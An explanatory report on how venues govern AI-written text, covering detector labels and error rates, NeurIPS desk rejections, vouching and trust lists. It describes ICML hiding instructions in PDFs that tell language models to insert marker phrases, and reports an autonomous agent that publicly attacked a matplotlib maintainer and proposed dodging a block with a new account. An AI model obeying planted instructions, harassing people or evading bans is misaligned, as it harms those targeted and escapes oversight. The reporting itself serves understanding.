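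On 3 July the moderators dropped the disclosure requirement. The forum now runs Pangram on every post and displays one of three labels, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or no label. The moderators had already been using the software to decide whether a post needed a disclosure, and had found it remarkably accurate. They chose broad bands to avoid relying on precise scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. Authors can save a post as a draft to preview its label, and can ask the moderators to reconsider it. Comments and short posts get no label, though the moderators would still like authors to mention AI use there.

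Using a detector to label AI-written text largely removes the incentive to stay silent, because an author who says nothing gets the same label as one who discloses. Authors still have an incentive to disguise the text until the detector misses it.

### Objections to the labels

Dictation was the first difficulty on LessWrong. When the moderators cleared Nanda's dictated posts, they noted that the posts scored zero on the site's detector. That left others unsure whether the real test was the written definition, the detector or a moderator's judgment.

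Borrowed phrases are harder to handle by rule. The policy counts language borrowed from a model as model output. One user described telling a model about a recurring experience, which the model characterised as a process in the mind "having reached equilibrium". It is unclear whether that phrase belongs in a block if the user adopts it and explains it in their own words. Another reader thought the rule unworkable because it could apply to somebody who talks to a model and then writes the whole post by hand. The moderators generally allow scattered changes to individual sentences, so a single phrase should be fine, although a literal reading of the policy would still cover it.

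Nanda also objected that the block treats very different amounts of human work alike, and suggested that authors choose a tag from a scale. A moderator replied that the policy is meant to let readers take a statement like "I was surprised" as the author's own report, and that a tag such as "50% AI written" would do almost nothing to help with that. Readers would still have to guess whether the author or the AI wrote the statement. The EA Forum's labels are close to the scale Nanda wanted, and the same objection applies to them.

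On the EA Forum, Brad West argued that wording is the wrong thing to label. A person can restate a model's faulty reasoning in their own words and get no label, while a person who checks everything and works through many drafts with a model gets one. Nick Laing accepted that this could happen but still wanted the label. Laing thought that votes can deal with bad arguments, but that readers can't tell whose words they are reading and have a right to know. West's objection is a good one if labels are meant to indicate quality, which they do badly, but it is weaker if they are only meant to show whose words the reader is seeing.

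### A dictated post under both rules

Suppose Ana, an established user of both forums, talks for 20 minutes about her 60 models and asks Claude to tidy the transcript. The outcome depends on how much Claude changes and, under some rules, on what she discloses.

| What happens | LessWrong, 2026 | EA Forum, from 7 May 2026 | EA Forum, from 3 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude removes stutters and rewords a few scattered sentences | Ordinary text, no block | No note needed | Probably no label |
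| Claude rewrites most paragraphs and Ana follows the rule | The rewritten text goes in a block naming Claude | Note at the top | Probably "Mostly" or "~Entirely" |
| Claude rewrites most paragraphs and Ana says nothing | Rejection if the score is above the threshold, otherwise the post appears as her own writing | The post appears as her own writing unless a moderator notices | The same label as if she had owned up |

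If Ana thinks the rewritten version says exactly what she meant, she can ask LessWrong's moderators before publishing whether she may leave out the block. On the EA Forum she can dispute the label, but the label describes the wording, and even a faithful rewrite may read like a model's prose.

A detector's mistake hurts her more on LessWrong. If the detector wrongly flags the lightly tidied version, LessWrong rejects the post, while the EA Forum publishes it with a label she can contest.

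But LessWrong's readers learn more when she follows the rule. If she adds a paragraph of her own after the block, saying which of the sixty runs looked odd and why she doesn't trust them, LessWrong's readers can see that she wrote it. On the EA Forum, the same "Mostly AI-written" label covers that paragraph and everything else.

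## Detecting machine-written text

When authors don't disclose how they wrote a text, or misreport it, a venue can only infer the text's provenance. Most venues that try this use a detector. LessWrong uses a detector's score to reject posts and the EA Forum uses one to label them, so a detector's mistakes harm authors on both sites.

### How a detector scores a text

Nakajima and Mizuno built their own detectors in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT, and had 23 versions of language models rewrite them. They then trained a small language model on pairs of originals and rewrites until it could tell them apart. The detector learned on its own which differences in wording separated the two groups.

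A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged as machine-written. Nakajima and Mizuno set theirs so that the detector would flag 1% of human-written abstracts it hadn't seen in training. A lower threshold catches more machine-written text but also flags more human-written text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution decide what share of human writers it is willing to accuse wrongly, then set the threshold to stay within that limit. This also makes detectors easier to compare, since a score of 0.5 can mean different things on different products.

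According to NeurIPS, Pangram splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags every window above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows it flags. A 6,000-word paper has about 20 windows, so 15 flags would give it a score of 75%. That doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that a model wrote the paper, or that a model wrote 75% of the words. Some flagged windows may be only partly machine-written, and a window at 0.76 counts as much as one at 0.99.

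These methods all measure wording, which was Brad West's objection to the EA Forum's labels. If Claude rewrote Ana's own draft about her sixty models, her paper could score close to 100% AI-written. Ben could score zero by writing up his chatbot's finding in his own words.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model either improve the prose of published abstracts or write new ones from the articles. For papers from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% of the improved abstracts and 97% of the new ones. A flag is therefore weak evidence of whether the model improved an abstract or wrote it, and no evidence of who had the ideas in the article.

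### The arithmetic of false accusations

Suppose a preprint server receives 40,000 papers, 5% of them AI-written, and runs a detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The detector correctly flags 1,800 of the 2,000 AI-written papers and wrongly flags 380 of the 38,000 human-written ones, so about 17% of its flags are wrong.

If only 1% of the papers are AI-written, the same detector makes 360 correct flags and 396 wrong ones, so more than half of the accused authors are innocent. The detector is no worse than before, but there are now 99 human-written papers for every AI-written one. In general,

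share of flags that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of papers that are AI-written, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. When p is small, a venue that wants to avoid false accusations should care much more about f than about d.

The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of texts a person submits. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who writes five texts unaided has a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked two commercial detectors on university applications from before ChatGPT and found that they falsely flagged a larger share of applicants than of essays. Running several detectors and acting on any flag has a similar effect. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each set to a 1% false positive rate, 11.9% of the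 human-written abstracts were flagged by at least one detector.

### Measured error rates

Pangram's measured false positive rate is much lower than 1% in most independent tests. The best way to measure it is to run Pangram on text from before ChatGPT, where almost any flag must be a mistake. Jabarian and Imas used news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Karr and colleagues used abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and Nakajima and Mizuno used *PNAS* abstracts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a newer version, Pangram 4, on web pages from a control period. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, used articles from American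 newspapers and magazines.

| Test | Human-written texts | Texts Pangram flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 150 articles | 3 |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0 at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0 |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | 1 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 2 |

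Other detectors vary widely in how often they flag human text. GPTZero also flagged none of Epoch AI's human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. In Jabarian and Imas's test, a free detector trained on the output of a 2019 model flagged 95% of the human passages at a threshold of 0.5. A venue choosing a detector therefore can't learn much from general claims that detectors do or don't work.

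At a rate of one false flag in 5,000, the server in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 8 authors instead of 396, if 1% of its 40,000 papers were AI-written. But a single error is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval reaches 0.11%, or about 44 authors. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* puts the company's false positive rate on academic essays at 0.004%, or one in 25,000. None of the tests of scholarly writing is large enough to confirm that.

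Detection rates are less stable. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram labelled between 6.5% and 79.8% of machine-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on which model rewrote them. Differences in vocabulary between models may explain this variation. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors only on a company's earlier models, the detectors usually still worked on the next model, but they failed badly on two models that used a noticeably different vocabulary, catching 3.8% of the rewrites from one of them.

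Misses like these don't make a flag much less trustworthy. If the server's detector caught only 20% of AI-written papers and wrongly flagged one human-written paper in 5,000, it would still flag about 80 papers correctly and 8 wrongly. But enforcement would be arbitrary, because two authors who broke the same rule could be treated differently because they used different models. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version used in this study, so a venue would need to test the current version before relying on either error rate.

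### Short texts, light editing and second-language writers

Pangram makes more mistakes on short texts. Jabarian and Imas found no false positives on novel extracts and résumés, which averaged about 800 to 1,000 words. With thresholds tuned to each type of text, the false positive rate was 0.5% for Amazon reviews and 0.75% for restaurant reviews. For restaurant reviews under 50 words, it was 2.5%. This supports the EA Forum's decision not to label comments and short posts.

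Light editing is a bigger problem, partly because people disagree about whether flagging it is a mistake. Pangram flagged none of the original 2013–15 abstracts in Karr and colleagues' sample, but it flagged 64% of them after the model had improved the prose. Karr and colleagues treat this as a risk to honest authors, since many institutions allow help with language. But their prompt asked the model to rewrite the abstract, not just correct its grammar, and LessWrong's rule would require much of the result to go in a marked block. A flag on such a text is accurate about the wording, and it becomes a false accusation only if the venue treats it as proof that the author didn't do the work.

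Labels for partly machine-written text are probably less reliable than those for fully machine-written text. In the admissions study, Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled old essays as AI-written, but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when a "mixed" verdict counted as AI use. GPTZero's rose only slightly, unless the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts, which made it about ten times as high. Epoch AI found no mixed verdicts among its 495 human passages, but those were by well-known writers, which the applicants presumably were not. Of the EA Forum's labels, authors may well have most reason to dispute "Partly AI-written".

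The best-known evidence of bias against second-language writers concerns older detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The essays that every detector flagged had low perplexity, meaning that a language model found their words easy to predict. Language models and people with a limited vocabulary both tend to write more predictable sentences.

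Epoch AI notes that Pangram doesn't use perplexity, so the TOEFL result may not apply to it. But there is little direct evidence either way, because *PNAS* abstracts have been through an editorial process and Epoch AI chose established writers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examines academic writing by non-native speakers, but its 13 publicly available detectors don't include Pangram or GPTZero. For now, the clearest risk to second-language writers comes from AI editing, because they have the most reason to ask a model to improve their prose.

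### Expert readers

People can also detect machine-written text if they often use language models for writing. Russell and colleagues hired nine readers to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by people or by models. Half of the articles were by models. Four of the readers rarely used language models or never used them for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, though they were confident in their answers. The other five often used models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles. Individually they were less reliable, and one of them wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in a batch of 60.

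The articles were all under 1,000 words and needed no specialist knowledge, so the result may not carry over to research papers. It does suggest that a moderator's hunch isn't very reliable unless the moderator knows how models write, and that second and third opinions help. The readers earned $2 per article, so a panel of five cost $10. At that price, a panel would cost $400,000 for all 40,000 papers, or about $22,000 for only the 2,180 that the detector flagged in the first example. Papers are much longer than these articles, so the actual cost would probably be higher.

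Experts can also give reasons for a verdict, such as a stock phrase or a vague, optimistic conclusion, but Pangram can't do this in any detail. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, describes the detector as essentially a black box, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. An author who wants to contest a score therefore has no specific reasons to rebut, and has to show how they wrote the text.

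### The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track

NeurIPS has made the most consequential use of a detector on research papers so far. Its 2026 position paper track allowed AI in the research but required people to write the paper, using AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and confirm they had followed the rule.

The organisers reasoned that machine-written prose adds little to a paper whose main contribution is its argument, and that it can drift from what the authors meant, leaving reviewers to find the errors. An author could verify every line and make sure the model only rephrased their own ideas, but a reviewer can't tell whether they did. The organisers concluded that they couldn't rely on authors' declarations because too many submissions appeared to break the rule.

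More than a quarter of the submissions scored 100% on Pangram, so the organisers ran the same software on other sets of papers. These included papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers in style, and submissions to NeurIPS's datasets track.

| Papers | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
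| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The 2022 FAccT papers serve as a control because they predate ChatGPT. The software gave none of the 159 a score of 50% or more. Scores in both NeurIPS tracks rose sharply between 2025 and 2026. This rise is hard to explain without more AI writing, because a detector that only mistook argumentative prose for AI writing would have given similar scores in both years.

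The organisers worried that a few machine-written sentences might cause the detector to flag a whole 300-word window, so they tested windows of about 100 and about 50 words on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. The average score fell from 100% with the default windows to 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows. The organisers chose 100 words because the smallest windows missed too much. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. For most papers, the text and the detector were the same both times, so a Pangram score means little unless the venue also reports the window size.

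On 2 June 2026, the organisers announced that they would desk-reject 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, with no appeal in normal circumstances. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, describes these as papers that Pangram had detected as fully AI-generated, but the criteria were broader than that:

- 77 papers scored at least 90%.
- 79 scored at least 80%, and either an author had submitted several single-author papers, at least one of them above that score, or an author had another paper desk-rejected.
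- 22 scored at least 50%, and the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% without any of these further signs. Their authors had until 15 June to provide evidence of how they had written the paper or face rejection. They had to share a version history with a draft from before they used AI, the version just after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI's edits had added no new substance and had been checked by people. This is much better evidence than a score, but authors who hadn't kept their drafts couldn't produce it in two weeks. The organisers expect such records to become standard.

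One objection is that nobody had properly validated Pangram on position papers. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, which he had earlier doubted, but warns against assuming that a company's error rates will hold in real use. NeurIPS relied partly on audits that reported a false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, 969 entirely human-written papers would produce about one false flag. But the main independent audit, by Jabarian and Imas, included no research papers. The FAccT control is closer to position papers, but its result of 0 false positives out of 159 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%, or 18 papers in 969.

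The organisers also tested which kinds of AI help Pangram would flag. They took one 100-word extract from each of ten FAccT papers and gave GPT-5.5 tasks ranging from proofreading the extract to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the uses that the rule permitted and flagged the clearly forbidden ones. With only ten extracts, though, the true rate of flagging for any permitted use could be as high as about 26%. Karr and colleagues found a much higher rate for improved abstracts, which suggests that the result depends on how freely the model rewrites.

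Pangram probably flagged very few papers written without AI. Karr and colleagues' older abstracts included 152 from political science and theology, where papers are closer to position papers than those in chemistry are, and Pangram flagged none of those either. Mistaken rejection was most likely for authors who had used a model heavily for what they sincerely regarded as copy-editing. Some of the 79 papers in the second group could also have been denied an appeal because of a co-author's other submission, which is weak evidence about who wrote the paper being rejected. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published a reply to these objections or the number of appeals that succeeded.

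### Hidden marks at ICML 2026

ICML, another leading machine learning conference, used a different method on reviewers. For 2026, its Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers only if they were willing to follow it as reviewers. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they were happy with either.

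*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference checked reviews for machine-written text. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model that read it to include both phrases in the review. A person reading the paper normally wouldn't see the instruction, and the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If a review contained both phrases, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model and used some of its output.

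The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. They deleted the reviews and removed 51 of the reviewers from the pool because more than half of each one's reviews were affected. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. ICML rejected those papers, 497 in all, or about 2% of submissions.

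This is much stronger evidence than a detector's score. A detector with a 1% false positive rate, run on all the reviews, would have flagged about as many as ICML did even if every reviewer had written unaided. ICML calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A was 1 in 10,000. People also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned finding the hidden text. The method doesn't depend on whether a review sounds machine-written, so it shouldn't disadvantage second-language writers.

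The count is a minimum, since the organisers expected to catch only the more careless cases. The marks also don't show whether the reviewer read the paper or agreed with what the model wrote. ICML said it wasn't judging the quality of the reviews, and it didn't need to, because Policy A banned any use of a model. But the penalty also affected the reviewers' co-authors, who may not have known about the violation.

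Hidden instructions can also mislead honest reviewers. The Transmitter, a science news site, reports that NeurIPS used them too, and that a reviewer named Auer found one in a paper. Auer assumed the authors had planted it and rejected the paper, then withdrew the objection after finding another in a second paper and reading about the practice online.

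## Human sponsors and vouching

Detectors and hidden marks give evidence about who wrote a text, but they don't show whether anyone will take responsibility for it. Some venues separately require a person to vouch for the text or its author.

### What a sponsor promises and risks

A vouch needs a person who makes it (the sponsor), something they vouch for, and a consequence for them if they are wrong. The sponsor may vouch for a text, another person or an agent. The consequence may be a ban, the loss of a privilege or a damaged reputation.

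Disclosure is different from vouching. Ana could truthfully disclose her agent's work on a paper she had never opened, and she could vouch for a paper without saying who wrote the text.

When a sponsor vouches for a person, the vouch also covers texts that the sponsor hasn't seen. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), a proposal for managing AI contributions to open-source software, points out that a known contributor may submit work that is mostly a model's, while a newcomer may have checked an agent's work by hand. It concludes that reviewers need evidence about the particular change as well as about the contributor. Code from a contributor who needs no sponsor still has to be reviewed. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that a member of the steering committee of Node.js, a widely used programming tool, submitted 19,000 lines of code generated with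 Claude. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

### LessWrong's rule for people and agents

The 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* asked established users to vouch for each text they had written with AI. It also told them to add significant value and to leave out any information they couldn't verify, hadn't verified or didn't understand. At its suggested pace of a minute per 50 words, Ana would spend 80 minutes on a 4,000-word paper, which is enough time to find the two false references but not to repeat any of the runs.

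The penalties didn't quite match the promise. A moderator said in the comments that the team rejected posts that looked machine-written and could then warn users, delete their posts or ban them. It was taking such steps against several users a day. So a user risked more by vouching for a true claim in a chatbot's prose than for a false claim in their own. This was probably unavoidable, since moderators can judge style in a minute or two but usually need longer to judge truth.

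The labelled content blocks have since replaced the part of the policy about people, but the moderators left the part about autonomous agents unchanged. An agent may type and submit a post, but only if a person has worked on it seriously alongside the agent and will vouch for what it says. The post must also list an existing human account as its main author, so downvotes on a bad post count against an account that somebody has spent time building up.

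Some users would prefer agents to build their own reputations. One commenter on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* wanted each model to have its own account, gain or lose karma, and answer for its mistakes as people do. Readers could then see which models write good posts. But a bad record deters an author only if they care about it and can't easily start again, and an agent's operator can open a new account in seconds.

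### The exception for an agent with a secret

The policy lets an agent post without a human collaborator only if it has information that isn't widely known and believes, after thinking it through, that publishing it would substantially increase the probability of a good future for humanity. The agent may then post even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. The moderators add that the exception is more likely to apply if the agent is the only copy of itself, if its abilities match or exceed what most experts think AI can do, and if the public doesn't know it exists. An agent that is unsure should contact a moderator.

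These conditions suggest that the moderators had whistleblowing in mind. An unreleased model inside a company might learn of something dangerous, and the people who could vouch for its report might be the ones hiding it. The conditions also exclude the much more common case in which a user has persuaded a public chatbot that it holds a vital secret. One commenter assumed that developers would try to block their agents from reading pages that encourage whistleblowing. The commenter suggested giving an email address as well as a link, because an agent might still learn the address if the text of the policy leaked into its training data.

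The main criticism in the comments was that the exception counts only benefits to humanity. A commenter who campaigns for animals asked why an AI shouldn't also be allowed to speak up for animals or AI systems, and compared the rule to a forum where children may speak only if it benefits adults. Another user replied that the rule already covers most of this, since many people care about animals and some care about AI welfare. The first commenter objected that, on that reading, an animal's suffering counts only if it upsets a human. The objection is fair in principle, but in practice an AI with evidence of serious cruelty to animals or AIs could probably argue that humanity's future would be better if people knew.

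A bigger problem is that the exception removes the sponsor when readers most need one. They can't question a secret model's developer, and they can't easily tell a real report from a hoax by a person pretending to be an AI. The moderators would have to judge a report by evidence that readers could check, such as documents. LessWrong doesn't appear to have announced any post accepted under the exception.

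### arXiv's endorsements

arXiv asks established authors to vouch for people. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a reputable university or research institution. As Library Learning Space reports, since 21 January they have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to a rising tide of fraudulent submissions.

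Some people still get an endorsement automatically. According to arXiv's page on *Math Endorsement*, an account may qualify if its owner has an institutional address and has claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. A doctoral student might qualify this way after their supervisor posts their joint work. The supervisor has in effect vouched for the student by listing them as an author.

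A university email address was weak evidence because universities give one to nearly everybody. An endorsement shows that at least one researcher in the field was willing to let the newcomer in. But once the newcomer has posted in a section, they don't need another endorsement there, so an endorser who read one careful paper has also enabled the newcomer to post careless ones later.

The endorser also has little at stake, though an endorsement still counts as a vouch by the definition above. The severe penalties fall on authors, who risk a year's ban for submitting unchecked model output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that they must then get later papers accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting them. An endorser presumably risks some embarrassment and perhaps losing the ability to endorse anyone else.

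### Trust lists in open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code and let strangers propose changes, which a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to review. At about the same time as research venues, these projects ran into the problem that contributions take little effort to write but a lot to review. Yang and colleagues studied 67 projects and communities that had explicit rules on AI contributions in February 2026. They classed 14 as prohibiting such contributions, 13 as relying on ordinary quality standards, and 40 as accepting them on conditions, which typically include a human who is accountable for the work. CloudNativePG, a database project, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer's question. The sample included only projects that had written rules, so it doesn't show how common any approach is in open source generally.

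The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto built a tool for recording whom a project trusts. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted its launch on 7 February. The tool, Vouch (2026), keeps a text file of usernames in the project's public folder. Maintainers and other collaborators with enough authority can comment "vouch" to add a name, or "denounce", with an optional reason, to block someone. The project can set the tool to automatically close pull requests from anyone who isn't on the list. Vouch can also read other projects' lists, so that a contributor trusted by one project can be accepted by another.

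Hashimoto uses the tool for Ghostty, his program for typing commands to a computer. A newcomer opens a discussion with a short post, written without AI, saying what they want to change and why. If a maintainer approves, the newcomer may submit code, including AI-written code, as long as they can explain it without an AI's help. People who contributed before the system began must go through the same process. Anyone who repeatedly breaks the rules or submits poor work goes on a public list of people who have wasted the maintainers' time.

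Under Vouch, the contributor bears the consequences. Vouch's instructions leave those consequences to each project and list no penalty for a maintainer who vouches for the wrong person. Maintainers still have a reason to be careful, because they or their colleagues will have to read whatever the newcomer submits, which an arXiv endorser usually won't have to do.

That reason no longer holds when other projects use the list. Soon after the launch, a programmer using the name rosslazer announced in *Show HN* a site that collects every public Vouch file and computes a reputation score for each user. Vouches from popular projects count for more, and rosslazer planned to let projects approve contributors automatically based on the scores. But a vouch at Ghostty means only that a maintainer there liked someone's description of a change. Another project that accepts the score still doesn't know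 whether the person understands its code, and its maintainers will have to review the person's work if the first project's judgement was poor. Shared denouncements are riskier still, since a single maintainer's mistake or grudge could shut someone out of many projects.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an autonomous agent submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed it. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh replied that the post was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed pull request. In another post, the agent said it had hit an obstacle when PySCF, a chemistry package, blocked one of its contributions. It suggested closing that request and reopening it from a different account.

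404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent called Tom that wrote several angry blog posts after Wikipedia editors banned it. Tom complained that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own topics.

A trust list would have solved part of the matplotlib problem. Blocking an agent by name fails if it can return under another one, as this agent proposed to do at PySCF. A project that closes requests from everyone it hasn't approved would close the new account's requests too. Shambaugh also wouldn't have had to refuse the agent personally. Yang and colleagues quote a matplotlib maintainer's remark that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code", and an automatic refusal takes almost no effort.

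But no list could have prevented the blog post, because the agent published it on its own site. Only the person running the agent could have stopped it, and Shambaugh couldn't tell who that was. Operators can leave such agents running unattended, with an instruction to resume every half hour, so the operator may not have known about the post. A named sponsor would at least have given Shambaugh someone to ask to take it down.

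### Tying an agent to a legal person

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a general method called identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. In a simple version, an operator proves their identity to a trusted service, which issues the agent a digital credential. The agent presents the credential when it opens an account or submits a paper. At that point, the venue needs to know only that someone can find the operator's name if the agent causes harm.

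On its own, identifying whose agent submitted a paper is weaker than vouching, because it doesn't show that the person read the paper or even knew about it. It does give moderators a reliable target for penalties. LessWrong's requirement of an existing human account serves part of the same purpose with less effort, since a person who opens dozens of new accounts in a few minutes still can't give them two years of good posts.

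Identity binding would also leave some problems unsolved. If an agent defames someone, its operator, the developer of its model and the company hosting it may all deny responsibility, and a credential doesn't establish which of them is responsible. People could rent out their identities, much as paper mills already sell authorship. And the scheme works only on sites that require a credential. A journal could easily require one, but an agent could still publish an attack through any web host that doesn't.

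### A sponsor who doesn't read

The easiest way to get around a vouching rule is to vouch for a text without reading it, as some EA Forum authors apparently did.

Whether it is in a sponsor's interest to read a draft depends on the penalty for vouching for a bad one. Suppose 30% of an agent's 1,000-word drafts contain a serious fault that the sponsor would catch, and that readers would expose half of those faults if the sponsor didn't. A sponsor who skips the 20 minutes of reading then has a 15% chance of a penalty. A sponsor who cares only about their own time will read the draft if they would spend more than 20 / 0.15 minutes, or about two and a quarter hours, to avoid the penalty. A warning falls well short of that threshold, but losing an account that took years to build far exceeds it for an established user.

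A sponsor may also pass readers' questions straight to the model. Even if the answers are good, the sponsor is then only relaying messages. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a tool for checking code, say they don't want review to become "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance".

Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, propose testing authors directly. They observe that a signed declaration records that an author accepts responsibility but gives no evidence that the author understands the paper well enough to bear it. Their answer is a supervised exam on the author's own paper. The author uploads the paper and describes their part in it, and GPT-5.6 Sol writes the questions and grades the answers. The questions are of four kinds:

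- Multiple-choice questions ask which version of a specific claim matches the paper.
- Rationale questions ask why the authors made a choice that the paper doesn't explain.
- Background questions ask for an explanation of a concept that the paper takes for granted.
- Failure questions ask for a realistic condition under which the method or finding would break down.

Ana might have to explain why she tested sixty models rather than six, or name a kind of prompt for which the effect would probably disappear. She would struggle to do either if she had never opened the file.

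The team tried the exam on 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, mostly doctoral students in computing and cognitive science. Each took it twice, once on a paper they had helped to write and once on a stranger's paper they had received a day earlier. Each exam had eight questions and a 15-minute limit. Participants averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. If you picked one exam of each type at random, the one on the person's own paper would have the higher score about 90% of the time. Without the multiple-choice questions, which people could answer by searching the PDF, this figure rose to 93%.

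This is a good result for a prototype, but the exam isn't accurate enough to justify rejecting papers. Payan and colleagues put the best false positive rate, the share of real authors who would wrongly fail, at around 20%. At that rate, if 50 of 1,000 authors didn't understand their papers and all 50 failed, 190 of the other 950 would fail too, so 79% of those who failed would be innocent. The team says the 20% compares favourably with how often expert reviewers disagree about which paper is better, but disagreeing about a paper's merit is much less serious than doubting that someone wrote it. They accept that a poor score shouldn't count as proof of a violation, and many participants wanted a way to contest a poor score.

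Many of the errors came from the grading. Of the 31 participants, 23 were unsure how much detail the exam expected. One scored 22.9 on their own paper after the grader rejected their account of something they had devised. "I made this myself!" they protested. Three got questions about parts of the work that only a co-author could explain. Three junior researchers did worse on their own papers than on strangers' papers, which Payan and colleagues think probably reflects real gaps in their knowledge.

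It is less clear how well the exam would work against someone trying to beat it. The participants didn't know its purpose beforehand, so they had little reason to study the unfamiliar paper. One had asked an AI to walk them through it and still scored only 1.3. Another, who prepared for just five minutes, scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper relevant to their research, close to the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. On average, participants did not score significantly higher on unfamiliar papers from their own field than on those from other fields, but with only about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

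A sponsor who crams for the exam still learns the paper well enough to answer questions about it, so the exam serves part of its purpose. But the team acknowledges that a sponsor who is able to check a paper may not have done so. For example, a sponsor could fully explain why the agent trained sixty models and never confirm that it did.

### A sponsor with a hundred agents

Suppose someone runs a hundred agents, and each writes one 1,000-word post a week. Reading the posts at LessWrong's suggested pace would take the sponsor 33 hours a week. If the agents wrote 4,000-word papers instead, reading them would take 133 hours a week, which is impossible even without checking any experiments. A sponsor on this scale must be vouching for texts they haven't read properly.

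Who is penalized matters a great deal. If a sponsor runs a hundred agents and a venue bans only the one that submitted a bad post, the sponsor loses 1% of their output and can replace the agent the same day. Banning the sponsor removes access for all hundred agents at once. In the earlier example, each unread post had a 15% chance of exposure, so a person who posts one unread draft probably won't be caught, but someone who posts a hundred almost certainly will be at least once.

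By the same arithmetic, a sponsor who reads everything and misses a serious fault in only 1% of posts has a 63% chance of approving at least one bad post in a hundred. A venue that bans sponsors for a single mistake would therefore lose some of its best ones. It would do better to judge sponsors by their error rate, which requires knowing which agents belong to whom. LessWrong has this information because every agent's post has a human account as its primary author. A trust list contains only usernames, so a project using one can't tell from the list whether a hundred approved accounts belong to one person.

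Some projects also address the agents directly. JabRef, a reference manager, has a file instructing AI tools not to write entire pull requests or automate their submission. This can stop an agent that follows the instructions before anyone has to read its submission, but not one whose operator has told it to ignore such files.

### A good newcomer who knows nobody

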